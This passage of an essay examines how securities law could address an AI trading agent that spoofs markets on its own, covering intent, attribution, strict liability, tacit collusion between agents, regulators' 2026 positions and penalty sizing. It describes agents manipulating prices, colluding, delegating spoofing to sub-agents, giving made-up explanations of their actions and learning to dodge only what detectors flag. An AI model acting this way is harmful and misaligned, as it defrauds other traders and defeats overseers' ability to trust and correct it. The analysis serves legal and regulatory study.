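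Prosecutors have also charged spoofers with fraud under the older wire fraud statute. In 2019 Law Journal Newsletters called this theory untested, but a federal appeals court accepted it in 2022. The theory does not help against the fund, because wire fraud requires an intent to defraud.

### The human whom the law expects to find

Joseph Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk (not Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England), treats this as a problem with the design of American securities law. He writes in *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) that the law on manipulation has always assumed "an actor whose intent is to mislead the market". In another article in the series, he argues that enforcement more generally depends on "pinpointing who decided what, and why". When an agent plans and acts over long periods without human direction at each step, there may be nobody who fits that description.

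The problem is worse in criminal law, where punishment usually requires a guilty mind. Federal officials have said they are confident that existing powers are adequate for AI, but in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, Peterson and Nolette (2025) doubt that they are adequate for agents that act without direct human instructions.

In an article on investment advisers, Joseph Hall calls for Congress to act soon, which he contrasts with the trial-and-error enforcement that American authorities tried with crypto. The argument for waiting is that courts can adapt old rules to real facts, while a statute written now might fit the agents of 2026 but not their successors. The argument against waiting is that adapting the rules takes years. According to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), the SEC may settle such questions case by case, through litigation that could last years,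 and meanwhile firms would not know what the law required of them.

### Where the effect is enough

Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation (MAR) covers a transaction, an order or "any other behaviour" that gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. One indicator of manipulation listed in an annex is the extent to which orders change how the order book looks and are removed before they trade. The agent's 2,000 cancelled orders fit that indicator closely, whatever anyone at the fund intended.

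A trader can escape this part of Article 12 by showing that it had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice the national authority has formally accepted. The fund could show neither. The UK kept MAR after leaving the EU, so the analysis there is similar. Spoofing is not a separate offence there, as The National Law Review notes, but it can breach MAR, the Financial Services Act 2012 or the Fraud Act 2006. The criminal offences require intent or dishonesty. The EU's requirement that most member states criminalise manipulation likewise covers only serious, intentional cases.

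Although this seems to remove most of the difficulty, at least for fines, *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (Azzutti, 2024), a doctoral dissertation at Hamburg, still finds significant gaps in the EU's rules. It separates four scenarios: an AI that falls victim to manipulators, ordinary unintended consequences, conscious misuse by people, and autonomous misconduct by the AI, which is the fund's case. Azzutti argues that autonomous agents can manipulate markets or collude regardless of any specific human intent, and that this strains other legal concepts besides intent, including causation and whether a person could have foreseen the harm.

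He recommends a clearer, "harm-centric" definition of manipulation and stronger liability, both administrative and criminal. He also objects that enforcement differs between member states. For example, MAR's text may not require fault, but some national systems let an authority fine only those who were at least grossly careless, so whether the fund could be fined would depend on which country's authority took the case.

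An effect-based test also has the drawback that it works best against abuse that has already gone on for some time. If investigators disregard purpose altogether, they have to tell the agent's cancellations from a market maker's honest ones by the pattern alone, which they can do with 2,000 repetitions but probably not with three.

MAR may be worded broadly enough to cover abuses that involve no trading orders. The AFM suggests that authorities may need to reinterpret MAR's phrase "any other behaviour" to cover poisoned data. The person who planted the data would have sent a misleading signal even if only machines read it.

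### Treating the agent's acts as the user's

To hold the fund liable, an authority has to treat the agent's orders as the fund's own. Lawyers can do this in two ways, with different results.

The first treats the AI agent as an instrument. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law takes this view of computer programs, calling them "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On this view, the fund placed the 2,000 orders, just as if an employee had typed them. That is enough under Article 12 of MAR. It does not establish intent, because an instrument has no intent to attribute to the fund and the people using it meant no harm.

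The second treats the agent like an employee. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, the acts of an "official, agent, or other person" working for a company count as the company's acts. If a human trader at the fund had deliberately spoofed, the CFTC could hold the fund liable even if its managers didn't know. To extend this to software, a court would have to accept that a program can be a legal "agent" and that a model can form an intent. Even a log in which the agent wrote "large bids lift the price before I sell" might not prove intent, because Shkolnikov's experiments showed that a model may make up an explanation that fits what it did.

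A Singapore case about cryptocurrency trades raised a related problem. In 2017 a fault on the exchange Quoine led B2C2's trading software to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. The courts had to decide whether B2C2 had exploited a known mistake, but two programs had made the contracts, so it was unclear whose knowledge counted. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that what mattered was what the programmer knew from the writing of the program up to the trade, and B2C2 won.

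That solution works for a program that follows fixed rules, because the program's author chose those rules. The court limited its reasoning to such programs. The people who trained the fund's language model did not have this order or this fund in mind.

The AFM says that responsibility stays with whoever designs, deploys, operates, supervises or benefits from the agent, and that firms remain "fully accountable" however complex their systems are. To keep this workable, it proposes that every agent able to send, change or cancel orders have a "sponsor-of-record", a named person or company. Any agents that such an agent creates should inherit its regulatory status, so that the fund could not escape responsibility by letting its agent hand the spoofing to a second one.

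A sponsor gives an authority someone to pursue, but the law must still settle what the authority has to prove against that sponsor, and how to divide the blame when a developer designed the agent, a broker connected it and a customer benefited. Under American law, the SEC can pursue someone for helping with another's violation only if they did so knowingly or recklessly. A developer who learned of the spoofing and kept serving the agent might meet that standard, while one who only supplied the model probably would not.

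### Failed supervision and strict liability

An authority can avoid the question of intent by charging the fund with poor control of its agent. The SEC did this with Knight Capital, which paid a $12 million penalty in 2013 for breaking the market access rule. It did not need to show that anyone at Knight meant to flood the market with orders. In the EU, the AFM points out that RTS 6 already says trading algorithms should not behave in an unintended manner. A firm subject to those rules would be in breach if its algorithm did so, even if no one had proved manipulation.

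Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, predicts that AI will push the law away from punishing individuals for manipulation and towards rules set in advance for the whole system. Such rules suit an autonomous agent because a firm can test a program against them even if nobody can establish its intent.

In the United States, however, a firm could argue that the SEC's supervision rule doesn't cover AI agents. The rule lets the SEC sanction a broker or adviser that failed reasonably to supervise "another person" who commits a violation, and an AI agent is not a person. The CFTC's equivalent rule requires registered firms to supervise the handling of accounts diligently, and a firm can breach it without any underlying violation. Neither rule applies to private investors.

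Strict liability would make the fund pay even if it had tested and monitored the agent well. Supporters can argue that the fund chose to use the agent and kept the profit, while the traders the agent misled had no say. A fund that is liable only for poor supervision also has no reason to run fewer agents once it has passed every check. Under strict liability, it would pay for the abuse that the checks miss, so it would have a reason to use an agent only where the benefit outweighs that remaining risk.

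The objection to strict liability is that it punishes careful firms along with careless ones, and may keep small firms from using agents that would have traded honestly. It is also hard to justify imprisoning anyone under it. Limiting strict liability to repayment would address much of this objection. The fund would return the $1 million and compensate the traders its agent misled, whether or not it was at fault. A fine would require carelessness, and a criminal conviction would require intent.

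### Collusion without an agreement

Suppose instead that agents at two funds learn to buy less so that both earn more, like the speculators in the collusion experiments. No order is false, so the spoofing rules do not apply. Section 1 of the Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU treaty require some kind of agreement or coordination, and the funds have had no contact. Joseph Hall (2026) wrote in September that earlier in the summer he had treated as hypothetical systems that coordinate without any agreement among their users.

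Article 12 of MAR also covers conduct that secures a price at an "abnormal or artificial level". An authority might try to apply this to the two agents, but it would need to know the competitive price, which is available only in a simulation.

Some economists and lawyers therefore want a new test. Joseph Harrington, an economist at Wharton, proposed in 2018 that the law should prohibit pricing algorithms that reward rivals for keeping prices high and punish them for cutting prices. An authority could look for this in the code, or feed the algorithm invented market data and watch how it responds. To test a trading agent, it would simulate a market in which the agent's rival suddenly buys nine units instead of six. The agent is punishing the rival if it raises its own order from six to eight for a while and then returns to six, but not if it keeps buying six.

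This test needs neither an agreement nor a known competitive price, but it would catch only one of the two mechanisms that Dou and colleagues found. An agent that trades cautiously because of the learning bias never punishes anyone, so it would pass. A tester could also mistake an honest response for punishment, because an agent may have good reason to trade more after a sharp price move. The AFM asks for a debate on whether authorities need additional powers when the interaction of several models disrupts a market, even though no single model has broken a rule.

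### What authorities had decided by late 2026

On 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent the SEC 13 questions about many of these gaps and requested answers by 31 July (Foster and Sherman 2026). They asked what liability developers bear when their agents trade for retail investors, when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties, and whether Congress needs to pass new legislation. They also urged the SEC to revisit a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive technology, which it had withdrawn in 2025.

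The registration question matters because a registered firm has duties of supervision and record-keeping that a software company does not. The statutory definition of a broker is broad, but LexBlog notes that how it applies to a company that builds the connection between an AI model and the market is unsettled. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reports finding no published SEC reply as of 13 August, but this was one blogger's search, and the SEC may have answered privately or later.

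SEC officials have said more in public about existing duties than about new ones. The agency's chairman, Paul Atkins, told a meeting of financial regulators in March that "misconduct remains misconduct, regardless of the medium", according to Mondaq's *SEC Chairman Atkins On AI*. A month earlier, a senator had asked him whether brokers had adequate guardrails against AI agents that do something illegal. Atkins shared the concern but replied that "people are still experimenting", according to FedScoop's *SEC chair considers 'innovation exemption' for in-house AI testing*.

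In October the SEC's examiners said they would check whether firms' use of AI is consistent with their current legal duties (The National Law Review, *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*). That month, the head of the SEC's investment management division told advisers not to wait for guidance, which might come "too limited and too late" (Jarvis 2026, *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*).

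FINRA takes the same position. Its chief information officer, Steve Randich, said in October that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", and that FINRA wants each firm to have people who are accountable for its models (IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*). In the UK, the FCA already holds firms and their senior managers responsible for the AI they use. Four UK regulators said jointly in November that organisations remain responsible for the agents they deploy (reported in Poultney (2026), *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say*).

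The CFTC has come closest to promising new rules. Its chairman, Michael Selig, said in May that the agency might regulate how exchanges and other firms it supervises use AI (Corso 2026, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*). By October he was promising a "grounded" approach to AI agents and asking the industry for ideas (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*).

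These statements should discourage a firm from blaming its software. They do not settle whether the fund in the example has broken section 10(b), because that section forbids deceiving on purpose, and confirming that the duty applies does not establish whether the fund intended to deceive.

The EU AI Act adds little for now, since its high-risk list omits trading. It bans AI systems that cause significant harm by distorting people's decisions with "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". A lawyer might argue that spoofing does this to other traders, but the word "purposefully" would reopen the dispute about intent. Azzutti proposes separate rules for trading, modelled on the Act, with stricter duties for riskier systems that apply throughout a system's life, starting with its design.

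India, by contrast, requires registration before anything goes wrong. A February 2025 circular from SEBI, the Indian markets regulator, requires every algorithmic order to carry an ID from the exchange. It also divides the algorithms that outside providers offer to retail investors into "white boxes", whose logic the user can see and reproduce, and "black boxes", whose logic the user cannot. The provider of a black box must register as a research analyst, keep a research report on the algorithm, and register the algorithm again if its logic changes.

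A language-model agent seems to count as a black box under this definition. Registration would give investigators a named provider and a dated description to compare with the agent's conduct. But a strategy report describes a fixed-rule program much better than it describes an agent that may choose a new strategy every day.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose first that someone at the fund had planned the spoofing. The gain is $1 million, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. If F is the total that the fund must pay when caught, including the return of its profit, spoofing loses money on average only if

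0.1 × F > $1 million,

so F must be above $10 million. The delay before punishment raises this figure. If the fund can earn 7% a year on its gain and the penalty arrives ten years later, the $1 million has grown to about $1.97 million, and F must be nearly $20 million.

In the largest spoofing settlement, JPMorgan agreed in 2020 to pay $920 million. *Spoofing in Equilibrium* (Williams and Skrzypacz, 2022) cites the case as a sign of tougher enforcement. The CFTC's order divided the sum into about $172 million in surrendered profit, $312 million in compensation for other traders' losses, and a $436 million penalty. The total was about 5.3 times the gain. By this arithmetic, it would deter a bank that put its chance of getting caught above roughly 19%, but not one that put it at 10%, which would require ten times the gain.

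The comparison is rough because the parties negotiated the figures, the chance of detection is unknown, and the bank also faced legal costs and damage to its reputation. A jury later convicted two of its metals traders, and the prospect of prison can deter people who would not be deterred by a fine their employer pays. There is no equivalent deterrent when an AI agent placed the orders and nobody intended them.

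EU countries must set the maximum fine for manipulation at €15 million or 15% of annual turnover, or higher, for a company, and at €5 million or higher for an individual. If manipulation brings a gain of €1 million and has a 10% chance of being detected, the maximum for a company is high enough to deter it, but the maximum for an individual is too low unless national law goes beyond the EU minimum. UK law sets no upper limit on the FCA's fines for market abuse.

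In the actual example nobody weighed the gain against the fine. The fund decided only how much to spend on prevention. Suppose that an untested agent has a 5% chance of discovering the scheme, and that tests costing $30,000 reduce this to 1%. Tests then make sense for the fund if

(0.05 − 0.01) × (0.1 × F − $1 million) > $30,000,

which requires F to be above $17.5 million. A penalty of $10 million would cancel the expected profit from manipulation but would give the fund no reason to pay for tests. A fine for abuse that nobody intended may therefore have to be larger than one for deliberate abuse, although a judge would be inclined to set it lower.

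Better surveillance would reduce F, to $3.5 million if authorities caught half of all abuse. Authorities could also fine firms for skipping the tests, as they can under RTS 6, even if the agent has done no harm. That fine needs to exceed only $30,000 divided by the chance that an inspector notices, or $150,000 if inspectors notice one case in five.

### Penalties for a system that owns nothing

A fine on the agent would achieve nothing, because it has no money to lose. An authority or court could instead bar the model from trading, or order the fund to retrain or delete it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission similarly made the photo company Everalbum delete facial-recognition algorithms it had developed with customers' pictures. Deletion would be expensive for a firm that had built its own trading model, but it would cost the fund very little, since the fund rents its model and could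 rent another the same day.

Azzutti's dissertation separates deterring an AI before it acts from punishing it afterwards. The distinction matters for a system trained by reinforcement learning, because its developer can subtract a penalty from its reward each time it spoofs in a simulated market. The developer has every record of that market, so the chance of detection is close to 100% for abuses that a program can recognise. A penalty slightly above the gain is therefore enough, which is a tenth of what the real market would require. However, the agent learns to avoid what the detector counts as spoofing, which may be narrower than the legal definition.

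A language-model agent can take a fine into account only if its instructions or training lead it to. Even then it may not respond, as Onyame and colleagues found when they tested teams of agents. Threatening the agent is therefore a poor substitute for penalizing the firm, whose managers can disconnect the agent.

### Home-built agents and markets without a broker

A person who builds a trading agent at home is subject to the same bans as a bank, and the case of Navinder Sarao shows that authorities can enforce them even across a border. He traded American stock-index futures from his parents' house in west London, using a program he had commissioned to place and move large orders he did not mean to fill. American authorities charged him in 2015, the UK extradited him, and he pleaded guilty the following year. He agreed to give up $12.9 million of profit and pay a $25.7 million penalty. The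 case took years and relied on the exchange's records, the UK's cooperation and messages from Sarao describing the program he wanted.

Someone who downloads an open model and tells it to make money leaves no such messages. In the United States, the SEC could try a negligence charge if the trades were in shares, but it would have to establish what care an amateur owes to the market. In the EU and the UK, regulators might be able to fine the person for the effect of the orders alone, though the fine might be more than the person could ever pay. Recovering the profit, closing the account and banning the person from trading are more practical, but all three depend on a broker or exchange that can identify the customer.

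Some cryptocurrency markets have no broker. A program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, matches trades for anyone with a digital wallet, including an agent that controls its own. The AFM observes that intermediaries now stop agents from reaching ordinary markets directly, but that greater autonomy could create incentives to set up unauthorised routes around those intermediaries. It suggests that agents trading among themselves could legally count as a trading venue, so whoever runs the system would need a licence.

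On paper, the law reaches quite far. MAR applies to conduct outside the EU if it concerns an instrument that trades on an EU venue, and the EU's crypto-asset regulation has a similar clause. Results in court have been mixed. In 2023 the CFTC won a default judgment against Ooki DAO, an organisation that ran a trading program through the votes of its token holders. The court treated it as a "person", fined it about $644,000 and ordered it to shut its website. The judgment is a precedent for holding a group liable when it operates through code, but nobody appeared in court to defend the organisation.

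Prosecutors did less well against Avraham Eisenberg. In October 2022 he drove up the price of a token on the platform Mango Markets and then borrowed about $110 million of other people's cryptocurrency against his paper gains. A jury convicted him of fraud and manipulation in 2024. The judge overturned the verdicts in May 2025, partly because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district and partly because they had not proved that Eisenberg made a false statement to the platform, which ran automatically and had few rules. Eisenberg had planned the trades himself and had publicly defended them as a "highly profitable trading strategy". If an AI agent had found the same scheme unprompted, prosecutors would have lacked even this evidence that a person had planned it.

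In markets like these, authorities depend on companies that are involved in the trade and within their legal reach. An exchange that converts cryptocurrency into dollars can refuse the proceeds, and the issuers of some dollar-linked tokens can freeze those tokens. A developer that hosts the agent's model can close the user's account. If the model runs on the user's own computer and the profits stay on the blockchain, authorities have to identify the user before any rule on intent or attribution can help them.
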